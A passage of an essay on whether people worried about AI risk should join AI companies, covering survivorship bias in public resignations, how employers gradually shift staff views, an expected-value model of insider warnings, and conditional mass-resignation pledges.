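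Famous cases are a poor guide to whether people should join an AI company. Suppose 100 researchers worry about AI, and half of them take jobs at AI companies. Five later resign in public and become well known, while the other 45 stay and help build more powerful models. Anyone who looks only at the five will think that joining leads to public warnings, although 45 of the 50 who joined never gave one. They will also overlook the 50 who didn't join.

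The ACS member also doubted that most people can keep turning down money and status. He thought they seldom decide to do harm for a salary, because their beliefs gradually change until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligent people just find better justifications. He would rather change the rewards than ask for repeated sacrifice. One commenter answered that he could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but wanted to stay alive far more than he wanted a few million dollars. Ngo replied that he was writing mainly for people who were close to being able to resist such offers, because a few leaders who did it well would make it easier for everyone else.

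Both proposals could help, but rewarding restraint is hard. A funder could support groups that tell it in confidence which ideas they decided not to publish. But some of those ideas would never have worked, and people could invent dangerous-sounding ones to get the money.

### How an employer changes its staff

People who join a company to change it may underestimate how much it will change them. One effective altruist argued that most people think they influence others more than others influence them, but this can't be true of everyone, because any influence one person has is influence someone else receives. A new employee is also badly outnumbered. If their opinions move 2 per cent of the remaining distance towards their colleagues' each month, they will have moved about halfway after three years without noticing a sudden change.

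Ngo uses himself as an example. While writing his history of the field, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a post calling for more criticism of AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, even when he hardly cared whether he kept the job.

Colleagues can also teach a new employee something true, so a change of mind isn't proof of corruption. Working at an AI company doesn't always make people less worried, either. Coxon left more alarmed than most outsiders are, and Marks says the most senior staff are the most concerned. An employer may have more effect on what people think they should do about the danger than on how worried they are. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the risk well and had still concluded that the company must win the race.

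This matters a great deal to anyone who takes a job partly to be able to warn the public later. Suppose the work does 10 units of harm, a public warning from an insider would do 100 units of good, and there is a 30 per cent chance that one will be needed. If the employee is 90 per cent likely to give it, joining is worth

0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 17.

If three years of salary and friendships have reduced that likelihood to 25 per cent, joining is worth −2.5. New employees will probably estimate the likelihood from how brave they feel on their first day.

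People who join anyway can take precautions, such as living on much less than they earn, keeping close friends outside the company and telling other people in advance what would make them leave. These steps make leaving easier for someone who notices that their judgement has changed, but they don't guarantee that the person will notice.

### When others can follow

Coxon and Kokotajlo achieved more than most people who leave because they gave others something to act on. Coxon made claims that colleagues could confirm from their own experience. Kokotajlo drew attention to a specific agreement that the company could withdraw for everyone. The board that removed Altman gave almost no evidence, so even employees who might have agreed with it had little basis for supporting it. Someone who resigns quietly "for personal reasons" gives up whatever influence they had inside the company without gaining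 any outside it.

A resignation can make the next one easier, just as an early signature can encourage others to sign a letter. But if ten worried employees can have an effect only by acting together but instead leave one at a time over two years, the company can replace each of them before the next one leaves. Each departure also leaves the remaining dissenters with one fewer ally.

Soares and Nanda disagree about what would happen if every alignment researcher resigned at once. Soares thinks policymakers would be startled into asking what was wrong. Nanda expects companies could carry on by presenting much of their ordinary work on model behaviour as alignment research. The 2023 threat of mass resignation was effective because it came from almost the whole staff, including the people who built and ran the models. Safety researchers would have much more power if some of the colleagues who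 do that work joined them. Coxon did work of this kind, training models.

Employees could each pledge to stop work or resign if a particular event occurred, such as the company releasing a model against its safety committee's decision, but only if at least 100 colleagues had made the same pledge. Until both conditions were met, they would keep their jobs and their influence. The organisers would still risk dismissal if the company found out before enough people had signed. An independent lawyer or union could hold the names until the pledge took effect.
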